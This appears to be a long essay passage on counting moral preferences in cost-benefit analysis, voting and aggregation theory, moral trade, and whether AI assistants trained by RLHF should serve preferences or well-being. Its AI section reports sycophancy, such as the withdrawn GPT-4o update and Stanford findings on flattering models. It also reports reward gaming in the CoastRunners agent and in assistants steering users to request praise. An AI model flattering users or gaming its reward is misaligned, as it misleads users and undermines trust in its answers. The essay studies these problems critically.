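The Justice Department had already tried something similar while Sunstein headed the White House office that reviews regulations. For a rule on wheelchair access to toilets, it valued the time that users would save at $900 million. It also calculated that each access requirement would break even if the average American valued the better access it gave disabled people at between 2 and 7 cents a year, but it did not try to price the users' dignity.

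For a rule against rape in prison, the department used a survey in which people were willing to pay about $310,000 to prevent one rape. It concluded that the rule would be worth its cost if it prevented 1,671 of the 209,400 cases of sexual abuse in prisons each year, or less than 1%. But the survey had asked about rape outside prison. The department recognised that people might pay less to protect prisoners, but refused to treat that as a reason to lower the figure. Most people would probably approve of that decision, but it meant that the figure no longer measured what the public would pay to protect prisoners, because officials had replaced part of the public's moral view with their own.

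### Limits and objections

Posner and Sunstein know that their argument could justify counting almost any moral view. People would pay to ban pornography, contraceptives or Sunday trading, and some would suffer if the government allowed these things. Their main answer is that officials may ignore moral views that conflict with the Constitution or with statutes, such as support for racial segregation. Officials may also ignore sadistic preferences and willingness to pay that is based on factual mistakes, such as a false belief that genetically modified food is unhealthy. Anyone who thinks the state should interfere only to prevent harm to others can limit the method to cases where somebody is harmed. Posner and Sunstein doubt that Dworkin's charge of double counting applies to the cases that interest them, because an American's concern about suffering in Rwanda is a separate preference.

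These limits would keep a US agency from counting the worst views, but they are based largely on US law, not on the concern for welfare that leads Posner and Sunstein to count moral views in the first place. They accept that a strict welfarist might want to count even the segregationist's loss, and their legal limit would not exclude it in a country whose constitution allowed segregation.

More basically, willingness to pay may not measure the loss that Posner and Sunstein want to count. They say that if Sam would pay on principle but would not suffer when dolphins died, his payment should not count, because he loses no welfare. They suspect that most people do suffer, and conclude that willingness to pay is normally the best measure of the loss. But someone can suffer a little and be willing to pay a lot. Suppose Sam would pay $1,000 to save the dolphins, but only $50 to be spared the sadness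 of learning that they had died. The loss to be counted is his sadness, and using the $1,000 would make it look twenty times as large as it is. He would pay the other $950 for the dolphins' sake, and Posner and Sunstein have already said that the dolphins' interests need separate treatment.

"Preferences, Well-Being and Moral Views" acknowledges a problem with what it calls the moral budget. A survey might find that the average American would pay $5 a year to protect fish in the Atlantic, which adds up to more than $1 billion. But if surveys produced the same answer for a thousand other regulations, the average American would be paying $5,000 a year for moral causes, and hardly anyone would agree to that. If people saw the whole list, they might offer almost nothing for most items on it. Charitable donations are a more realistic guide in one way, because people actually spend the money. In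 the United States, they come to only about 2% of national income. But people may give less than they would be willing to pay in tax, because they distrust charities or want to be sure that others will contribute too.

Some people also have moral objections to the method itself. Hoffman and O'Shea (2002), in *Can Law and Economics Be Both Practical and Principled?*, review psychological studies suggesting that people sometimes don't want legal decisions made on economic grounds. If Ingrid would pay $100 to stop the council from putting a price on the marsh, a consistent analyst would have to count her $100 as a cost of doing the analysis. Posner and Sunstein would probably exclude it, as they do people's general feelings about regulation, because such reactions are too abstract to measure reliably. That may be sensible, but it omits the moral view that is most directly about the analyst's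 work.

### Current US guidance

Federal agencies follow Circular A-4 when they analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations. The White House budget office issued it in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but the Trump administration rescinded it early in 2025 and restored the 2003 version. Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the budget office had not rescinded a similar 2023 update to Circular A-94, the companion guidance to A-4.

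The change matters most for people outside the country. The 2003 text directs agencies to focus on citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects on foreigners separately. Under the 2023 version, agencies could more readily count benefits and costs worldwide. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, suggests that agencies could include foreigners and still focus on Americans by asking what Americans would pay for benefits to people abroad. He thinks research shows that they would pay something, though probably less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit.

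Suppose a pollution rule would cost Americans $40 million and bring $100 million in benefits, all of them to people in other countries. The rule would pass a worldwide analysis. If Americans would pay 30 cents for each dollar of foreign benefit, Cordes's method would value the benefit at $30 million, and the rule would fail. The same rule would pass if Americans became more generous and would pay 50 cents, even though the benefit to people abroad had not changed. Cordes would also have agencies report the full foreign benefit as an upper limit, so that decision-makers can see both figures.

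The 2003 text also deals with the problem of the park. It says that general concern for other people's welfare should add equally to benefits and costs, so agencies don't need to measure it. If people care about some others more than the rest, agencies have to consider this in both the benefits and the costs. The text separately covers the value people place on things they will never use. A federal agency deciding about the marsh could therefore ignore Rosa's general goodwill towards Tom and still count Ingrid's $250, provided that the figure came from a careful survey.

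## How else can conflicting moral views be combined?

If Ingrid's view about the marsh is a judgment about what the town ought to do, the strength of her conviction is poor evidence that she is right. Even if a careful survey shows that she would pay $250 to save the marsh, weighing that against Rosa's $300 may then be a mistake. The council could instead ask residents to vote on what is right, look for a conclusion they would all reach if they reasoned well, or let them bargain.

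### Votes as judgments

In 1986 the philosopher Joshua Cohen described an epistemic interpretation of voting, which Schwartzberg (2015) quotes in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*. This interpretation assumes a standard of correct decisions, such as an account of the common good, that does not depend on how anyone votes. A vote expresses a belief about which policy meets that standard, and voters may revise their beliefs in light of what others think.

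The philosopher David Estlund considers six meanings of "preference" in *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* and argues that none of them fits a democratic vote. He takes votes to be statements about the common interest, and thinks this solves a puzzle of Richard Wollheim's. Suppose Ingrid votes to keep the marsh because she thinks the town ought to keep it, and loses. As a democrat, she also thinks the town ought to do what the majority chose, so she seems to believe that it ought both to keep the marsh and to drain it. But if her vote was a claim about the common interest, she can treat the result as evidence that the claim was mistaken, which she could hardly do if her vote only expressed what she wanted.

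How good this evidence is depends on the voters. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes. It concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same chance p of being right, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that a majority of three is right is:

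p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case where all three are right, and the second covers the three ways exactly two can be right. If p is 0.6, the total is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so the group does better than any of its members. With 101 such voters the chance is about 98%, and it approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If p is 0.4, larger groups do worse, and a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time.

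Real voters do not make their mistakes independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and blame it for the conclusion that huge crowds are infallible. Suppose everyone in the town relies on the same report about the marsh. There is a 90% chance that the report is sound, in which case each voter is right with probability 0.7, and a 10% chance that it is misleading, in which case each is right with probability 0.4. One voter is then right 67% of the time and a majority of three 74% of the time. A very large electorate is right about 90% of the time, because it is nearly always right when the report is sound and nearly always wrong when it is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a similar theorem, in which large crowds make mistakes but do better than small groups.

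*Voting in Search of the Public Good* applies jury theorems to choices between policies, assuming only that voters are, on average, a little better than chance at choosing correctly. We can't check this assumption on moral questions, because there is no agreed list of right answers. Large majorities have also been confident of moral views that almost nobody now defends.

People may also be voting on different questions. Suppose 40 of 100 residents think the resort is wrong but vote for it because they would gain from it. The other 60 vote on what is right, and 15 of them favour the resort. It wins by 55 to 45, though only 40 residents would gain from it and only 15 think it right. Horn, in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, argues that every epistemic theory is wrong about what voters' choices are, and that democracy should add those choices up instead. Even if he is right about most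 voters, the council could still ask residents for their judgment and give them time to form one, though it could not stop Rosa from thinking about her need for a job.

### When majorities contradict themselves

If votes are judgments, a council will usually want reasons as well as a verdict. Suppose three councillors agree that draining the marsh would be wrong if and only if the marsh is irreplaceable and destroying irreplaceable places for money is wrong.

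| | The marsh is irreplaceable | Destroying irreplaceable places for money is wrong | Draining the marsh would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second councillor | Yes | No | No |
| Third councillor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

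The council could vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, which would save the marsh although two of the three councillors see nothing wrong with draining it. If it voted only on the conclusion, it would drain the marsh but could not give Ingrid a reason that most members accept, since one thinks the marsh is replaceable and another thinks replaceability doesn't matter. The choice of procedure decides the case, so whoever sets the agenda has a good deal of power. Voting on premises seems better if the council owes residents an explanation, but people can often describe the same disagreement with different premises.

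### What ideal advisers would prefer

The councillors might agree if they knew more and reasoned better. Some philosophers hold that moral facts consist in what people would prefer under such conditions. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, calls these views ideal-adviser accounts. In the version he studies, the advisers are actual people as they would be if rational, well informed and impartial. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, rests on a similar idea. Ideal-adviser accounts explain how people can be wrong about morality, since they may misjudge what the advisers would want, and why moral beliefs tend to motivate people.

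However, the advisers may disagree with one another. Someone then has to explain how their rankings determine what is morally better, and Adler points out that this is the kind of problem Arrow studied. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn the complete, transitive rankings of two or more people into one complete, transitive ranking of three or more options. It shows that no such rule meets all of these conditions:

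- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- Independence: the ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose the town could keep the marsh, drain a corner of it for a small hotel, or drain all of it for the resort, and three advisers rank the options like this:

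| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | Marsh | Hotel | Resort |
| Second adviser | Hotel | Resort | Marsh |
| Third adviser | Resort | Marsh | Hotel |

Two of the three prefer the marsh to the hotel, two prefer the hotel to the resort, and two prefer the resort to the marsh. The majority's ranking is circular, so it is not transitive. Other rules avoid the circle, but by Arrow's theorem each breaks one of the conditions.

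Adler considers several other ways to handle conflicting moral views. The simplest is to deny that ideal advisers could disagree. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that fully rational people would agree because a real justification for a desire is one that other people could also see as a justification. Adler replies that this assumes a great deal about what "rational" means. He imagines Sarah, who is impartial and well informed and favours much higher taxes for the sake of equality. She explains that equality fits the deepest values she and her parents have always held. Someone with other values need not accept that as a justification, but it is hard to find anything incoherent in her explanation.

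Another way out is to give up the requirement that the final ranking be complete. Adler proves that if the advisers could have any combination of rankings, and each of them counts equally, only one rule meets his versions of the remaining conditions. He calls it the Unanimity Rule:

x is at least as good as y if and only if every adviser ranks x at least as high as y

The rule never contradicts itself, but it often fails to rank the options. In the example, no option is better than, worse than or exactly as good as any other. A single dissenter among thousands of advisers would make two options incomparable.

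Majority voting also works if the advisers cannot disagree in every possible way. The options can be ordered by how much of the marsh they destroy. The first two advisers each have a favourite and like options less the further they are from it, while the third likes both extremes better than the middle. If nobody could rationally hold the third adviser's ranking, and the number of advisers were odd, majority voting would never produce a cycle. But Adler thinks the same rule should apply to every moral question. If there are enough other questions on which the advisers could disagree in any way, that requirement leads back to the Unanimity Rule.

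One can also drop independence, as the Borda count does. It gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. Suppose three advisers rank the marsh first, the resort second and the hotel third, while two rank the resort first, the hotel second and the marsh third. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the resort gets 7, the marsh 6 and the hotel 2. Without the hotel, the marsh would beat the resort by three votes to two. It is strange for the moral ranking of the resort and the marsh to depend on a hotel that nobody ranks first. Still, Adler suggests that the Unanimity Rule leaves so much undecided that giving up independence may be worth it.

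The remaining possibility is to measure how strongly the advisers hold their views and add up the results. Adler doubts that there is anything to measure. People readily say that curing someone's headache would do them more good than giving them a bigger television, but nobody says that a law on factory farming would leave a believer in animal rights "morally better off" than a sceptic. He goes too far in suggesting that moral goodness is only a matter of ranking, since people do say that one wrong is much worse than another. His doubt about comparing moral satisfaction between people is harder to answer, and it applies to any sum that includes Ingrid's conviction.

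### Moral trade

Bargaining needs no such comparison. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farm animals. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to his cause.

Suppose Victoria counts Paul's change of diet as a gain of 10 and her donation as a loss of 4, after allowing for the good it does. Paul counts her donation as a gain of 6 and giving up meat as a loss of 2. Overall, she gains 6 and he gains 4, each on their own scale. Neither has changed the other's mind, and nobody had to decide how many of her units equal one of his.

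People can trade even when they want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. They give the money to Oxfam instead. Suppose each thinks their own campaign uses money twice as effectively as the other. Each would then expect the opposing donation to cancel half of their own, leaving the equivalent of $500 for their side. Since Oxfam would get $2,000, both should agree to the trade if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

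People do make such trades. Kaufman (2015), in *Ethics trading*, describes sometimes passing up meat so that a vegan friend can eat some cheese. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped supporters of different candidates swap votes between states, and a federal appeals court later ruled this legal. Hanson had this kind of arrangement in mind when he argued that moral choices reveal preferences people can trade on.

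The parties have to trust each other in two ways. Victoria, for example, must believe that Paul is avoiding meat and that he would have kept eating it without the deal. Receipts and deposits help with the first problem but not the second. Someone who doesn't care about animals might even start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord answers that if such offers made things worse, people would stop making them. But each offer may be worthwhile for the person making it, even if people behave worse because they expect offers.

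The same weakness makes moral trade vulnerable to threats. A moral trade has to improve on what would happen without it, so a party who can make that outcome worse can demand more. Suppose the developer had planned to leave half the marsh alone, but tells Ingrid he will drain all of it unless she stops campaigning for better wages at the resort. If she believes him, she may prefer to accept, because by her own standards the bargain is better than what he threatens, though worse than if he had never threatened her.

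Even without threats, the result depends on what each side can offer. Ord notes that bargaining determines which mutually acceptable deal people reach, and that Victoria could pay people to give up meat. A millionaire who shared her views could pay thousands. Wealth therefore gives a moral view extra influence, as it does in surveys of willingness to pay, and the herons have nothing to offer.

There is also something objectionable about making people pay for what is right. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, Parliament paid £20 million in compensation to the slave owners. An abolitionist could reasonably support the payment as the quickest way to free people, while believing that the owners deserved nothing and the slaves were owed a great deal. If Victoria is right about animals, Paul should likewise have stopped eating meat without getting anything in return.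 This is no reason for her to refuse the deal, since refusing would not help the animals. But the deal doesn't settle which of them is right. Ord says only that a trade is better by the parties' own views. It could be worse by other people's views, or by the correct one, though he thinks this unlikely because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

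Suppose Ingrid and Rosa both come to support the small hotel. Ingrid expects the hotel to fail and the developer to leave the marsh alone afterward. Rosa expects it to do so well that he will build the full resort. They agree on the plan, but at most one of them will get what she hopes for.

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives the example of a poor country whose people all want a bridge to their richer neighbour. Some think it will sweep away the traditional way of life, and would be glad to see it go. Others want to keep the old ways and think the bridge will only make life a little more convenient. With invented numbers, and a value of 0 for not building:

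| | Chance that the bridge ends the old ways | Value if it does | Value if it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernisers | 90% | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Traditionalists | 10% | −20 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Average beliefs and values | 50% | −7 | 2 | −2.5 |

Both groups want the bridge, yet an observer who averaged their beliefs and their values would reject it. Mongin, who doesn't recommend averaging, argues that a preference alone gives an observer no reason to approve of anything. The observer's reasons have to come from people's reasons for their preferences, and here those conflict. He concludes that this unanimity has no moral weight, though the bridge may still be a good idea.

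This is a serious problem for the preference version of the weak Pareto principle, which ignores why people agree. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, also rejects that principle, calling it "an ill-begotten hybrid" that moves from what people prefer to what is good for them all. He thinks one should connect either preferences with what ought to come about, as democracy does, or each person's good with the general good.

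The discursive dilemma can produce the same kind of agreement. Suppose the councillors consider a third premise, that the town could create the jobs elsewhere, and think draining is wrong if and only if all three premises are true. Each councillor rejects a different premise and accepts the other two, so all three think draining is not wrong. Yet each premise has majority support, and together the premises imply that draining is wrong. Mongin (2008) compares the impossibility of combining judgments to spurious unanimity, and blames the requirement that a group accept whatever all its members accept.

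Mongin extends the argument to cases where nobody is uncertain about the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old ways and make life easier for the poor. One group wants only the first result and another wants only the second, but both support the bridge because each thinks the result it likes outweighs the other. Mongin says an observer still has no reason to endorse the bridge without first deciding which results are good.

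By that standard, the agreement between Victoria and Paul is also spurious, since she wants the deal for the sake of animals and he wants it to help the poor. But they are deciding about their own food and money, and they may make the deal whether or not an observer has reason to think it best. Mongin allows something similar for politics, where he thinks people can keep the right to decide even when their reasons differ. Ingrid and Rosa's agreement is worse, because it depends on incompatible predictions and would probably end if they compared those predictions. The council should therefore find out what each side expects a compromise to do before relying on it.

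### Weights that depend on the context

One can also give each moral theory a weight, perhaps according to how many people accept it, and choose the action with the highest weighted score. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that the weights should change with the circumstances. For example, a theory that judges actions by their consequences deserves less weight when nobody has time to predict the consequences properly. They show that changing the weights in this way can violate the weak Pareto principle, which here requires the combined ranking to place one action above another whenever every theory does.

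In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either scarce insulin in the left room or a patient in the right room. Act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, has a weight of 0.6. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates, has a weight of 0.4. The robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the weight of any judgment based on calculation by 0.1. Only one judgment escapes this, because two-level utilitarianism has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient. They then rescale the weights for each room so that they add up to 1:

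| | Score for left room | Weight for left room | Score for right room | Weight for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories favour the left room, but the right room wins. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same can happen with a broad class of methods that let the context change the weights separately for each action. They regard it as a form of Simpson's paradox, not a defect. In the best-known case of that paradox, women applying to the University of California, Berkeley, had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because they were more likely than men to apply to departments that were hard to get into.

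There may be good reasons to override the two theories here. Both favour the insulin because the robot predicts that a military blockade will continue, but in the example a fuller analysis would have shown that it will probably end soon. The theories agree because they rely on the same mistaken prediction, much like residents who vote the same way because they all relied on the same misleading report. The arithmetic does not correct this mistake. The right room wins because its total comes mostly from the theory that gives both rooms high scores, while the left room's total depends more on the theory that gives both low scores. If each theory had the same weight for both rooms, the left room would win, whatever the weights were. To correct the mistake, the robot would have to lower its estimate of how many lives the insulin will save.

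## Should an AI system serve what people prefer or what is good for them?

The designers of the firefighting robot gave it moral theories to weigh. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude rely much more on preferences. They record which answers people like better and train the assistant to give more answers like those. An assistant trained this way may give people what they prefer without doing them any good.

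### How preferences enter training

A company first trains a language model to predict text. At this stage the model can continue a document but is not much use as an assistant. Most companies then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes this process in three steps. People compare two answers to the same request and say which is better. Engineers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second program that scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. In a variant called Constitutional AI, another AI model makes many of the comparisons, following a list of written principles.

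The reward model usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then:

P(A is preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores 1 point more than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points more has an 88% chance. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would leave these chances the same. Engineers adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

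These gaps measure how consistently raters choose one answer over another, which may have little to do with how much better it is. Suppose 95% of raters prefer an answer with tidy headings to the same answer without them. The formula puts the gap at about 2.9. If only 60% prefer an answer that warns of a dangerous drug interaction to one that doesn't, because many raters don't notice the difference, that gap is about 0.4. Training then rewards the headings about seven times as much as the warning.

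It is also unclear what kind of preference a quick comparison records. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that raters typically answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions, not what they want as users. They are judging how good something is of its kind, as Tom did when he ranked the school essays, and they gain nothing when the answer they chose wins. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button is closer to expressing a personal preference, but only about what they can see at that moment, and like the rater, they are not ranking the ways their life might go.

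Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that a comparison also leaves out people's reasons, how strong their preference is, and whether they are thinking of themselves or of the public good. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, its raters considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but the training reduced these judgments to one score.

Researchers often overlook these differences. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. Most of the papers never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Broome complained of a similar ambiguity in how economists use "utility".

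### Answers that please without helping

Training of this kind can encourage sycophancy, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defines as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. In the best-known case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, in April 2025, partly to make its personality feel more intuitive. Peters reported in The Verge that the company withdrew the update about a week later. OpenAI admitted that the new version was "overly flattering or agreeable" and that sycophantic conversations could cause distress.

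OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The small number of users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it.

A defender of informed preferences could say that OpenAI had measured the wrong preferences. Many users complained once they noticed the flattery, so on reflection they wanted a more honest assistant. But people do not always notice flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested 11 models in 2025 and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use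 it again. They might have changed their minds if they had known how the flattery was affecting them, but a company could not have learned this from their ratings.

People ask for something different when they describe how an assistant should behave in general. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the principles that 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries said an AI model should always follow. Truthfulness was requested by 49% of respondents, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Another 18% objected to a model that is biased or tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

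Even respondents who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted facts that others might find offensive. Of the 15% who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% rejected the idea. Many respondents attached conditions that a choice between two answers cannot record, such as no abusive language "unless expressly requested".

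Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that models keep stating falsehoods because current methods fail to identify what people prefer. Another possible explanation is that companies know their users want accuracy but can't provide it. The responses averaged only about 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Still, they make it hard to argue that users simply want flattery. The same person can ask for an honest assistant and then reward a flattering one, much as Jack, the heavy smoker, can want to quit and still crave a cigarette.

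### Six possible targets

If quick comparisons are a poor guide, a developer has to decide what an assistant should aim at instead. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six possibilities, which correspond roughly to positions in the older dispute about welfare:

| Target | What the system does | Nearest position |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Respect for people's choices, taken literally |
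| Expressed intentions | What the user means it to do | Respect for people's choices, sensibly interpreted |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Samuelson's approach, and much of welfare economics |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Harsanyi, Railton and Fumagalli |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the user | Objective-list theories |
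| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Sagoff's view that moral views are judgments |

Suppose Jack has asked his doctor to help him quit smoking, but tells his AI assistant to order cigarettes. An assistant that follows his instructions orders some, and one that follows his intentions makes sure they are his usual brand. One that follows his revealed preferences might order the next carton before he asks. One that follows his informed preferences has a reason to hold back, because Jack has thought hard about smoking and would rather stop. One that aims at his well-being would have a reason to hold back even if he knew all the facts and had decided to keep smoking. One that follows moral values might conclude that Jack has the right to make his own decisions about his health.

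Gabriel finds problems with each target. A system that follows instructions may take them too literally. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and in the usual telling that included his food. An AI system trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following intentions avoids this literalism, but a person can intend something foolish or cruel.

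It is hard to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and behaviour reveals little about situations people rarely face, such as emergencies. This technical problem with revealed preferences adds to the familiar ones about harm, malice and adaptation to deprivation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

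Informed preferences correct mistakes about facts, but Gabriel cites David Hume's view that someone can be fully informed, choose effective means, and still have a terrible aim. Gabriel finds well-being more promising because people disagree less about its main elements, such as health, security and friendship. But an assistant shouldn't help someone steal, even if stealing would be good for that person. Well-being also leaves out any value that nature has in itself, which is what Ingrid cares about.

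Gabriel therefore prefers to align AI systems with moral principles, which can combine the other targets. One such principle, from John Stuart Mill, is that people should be free to do as they wish unless they harm others. An assistant following it would order Jack's cigarettes but refuse to help him steal them. This leaves the problem of choosing principles for people who disagree about morality.

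An assistant must rely more on its own judgment further down Gabriel's list. It needs to know little about Jack to follow his instructions. It needs a theory of what he would want if he knew more to act on his informed preferences, and a theory of what is good for him to promote his well-being. He may reject that second theory.

### The case against preferences as a target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the usual approach "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

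- People's behaviour is roughly what we would expect if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
- To be aligned with one person, a system should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- To be aligned with several people, it should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

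Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the first thesis that people make systematic errors, not just random ones. For example, the wording of a question can change the answer. Behaviour alone can't separate people's errors from their aims, since someone who loses at chess may be a weak player trying to win or a brilliant player trying to lose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to choices that people have thought about for longer.

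A utility function also assumes complete preferences, whereas real people have no settled preference between some options. People construct their preferences from reasons and values. An assistant that knows only that Rosa preferred the resort job to one in a shop can't tell whether she would like a job on a ferry, but it could make a better guess if it also knew that she wants to work near her mother.

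The usual argument for the second thesis is that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited. Suppose Ingrid prefers a marsh with a boardwalk to the same marsh without one, but cannot rank either against a hospital wing. She might trade the marsh with the boardwalk for the hospital wing, then trade the hospital wing for the plain marsh, and end up with something worse than she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that Ingrid can avoid this loss by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She still doesn't have to rank either marsh against the hospital wing.

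An AI system could also leave some options unranked, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this might make it safer. A system that had to rank every career might steer a student towards one before the student had formed a preference. Expected utility theory also doesn't cover which aims are acceptable, only how to pursue them, whether the aim is curing malaria or taking revenge on a neighbour.

The third thesis faces a problem because preferences change over time and between situations. Suppose an assistant scores 9 on average for praising people's essays and 6 for finding faults in them. If its training rewards the total score across all conversations, it will score higher by getting users to ask for praise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that rank outcomes within a task but have no preference about which task they receive. They admit that nobody yet knows how to do this on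 a large scale.

Their first objection to the fourth thesis is that it is hard to compare one person's gains with another's. They add that no system could calculate the best outcome for everyone, and that no company or government able to build such a planner would have an incentive to make it impartial. The question people are answering also matters. If most users say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, adding up their answers measures enjoyment but doesn't show that the model should reproduce the stories.

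Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should meet standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good general assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, respects the user's values without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people. The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but the standard determines how it should use that information. They think RLHF already works this way to some extent, because raters who judge whether an answer is helpful are teaching the system a standard of helpfulness.

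This describes what raters do more accurately than the usual talk of satisfying human preferences. But people disagree about what a good assistant would do for Jack. One might order the cigarettes without comment, another might first remind him of his plan to quit, and a third might refuse. The word "assistant" does not settle which is right, so people who disagree about whether to serve preferences or well-being will also disagree about what the role requires.

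A preference theorist could also say that a standard is justified only because informed people would prefer assistants to follow it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that a standard must be one that nobody could reasonably reject, which is different from being the one that satisfies the most preferences. Even if most users enjoyed a model that copied authors' work, the authors might still have good grounds to object.

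### Thick models of value

Another proposal is to record why people want what they want. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers need to align AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments that shape them. They describe how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement" in a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. An AI system that serves its company perfectly could therefore still leave that person lonely.

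They blame part of this on how institutions represent values. Preference rankings treat an addiction, a passing fashion and a deep commitment alike. Short written principles can be read in conflicting ways. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" might support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas without solving the problems.

Edelman and colleagues call their alternative "thick models of value". Li (2026) explains in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that thin concepts such as "good" evaluate something but describe very little, while thick concepts such as "cruel" and "honest" both evaluate and describe. A thick model restricts what can count as a value without deciding which values people should have. It might exclude mere means to an end, such as getting rich, or require a value to have grown out of real moral situations or to hold up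 across many people and circumstances. It might also require a new value to improve on an older one, for instance by correcting an oversight in it.

The most developed example comes from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), which defines values as criteria people use in making choices that are "not merely instrumental". A chatbot interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked what a good reply would pay attention to, whereas a comparison of answers might have recorded only that someone preferred a reply opposing abortion. Edelman and colleagues report that people who at first wanted the reply to quote the Bible later mentioned things like giving the girl a chance to talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in a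 given situation would become wiser. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

For an individual user, this approach falls between preference satisfaction and an objective list. If Jack says he cares about his health, the assistant could ask what he means. He may want to live as long as possible, or he may want to climb the stairs without stopping for breath. His wish to play football with his grandchildren would probably count as a value, but his craving for a cigarette would not.

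But the interview may change people's meaning as well as clarify it. Someone who wants the reply to oppose abortion may simply mean that abortion is wrong. Supporters of abortion rights could also accept a criterion about trusted mentors, so the interview has either revealed what the person really cared about or lost the point on which they disagree with others. Ingrid might start by saying that it is wrong to destroy the marsh for money, and end with a recorded value of "places for quiet reflection", which a developer could provide in the resort's garden.

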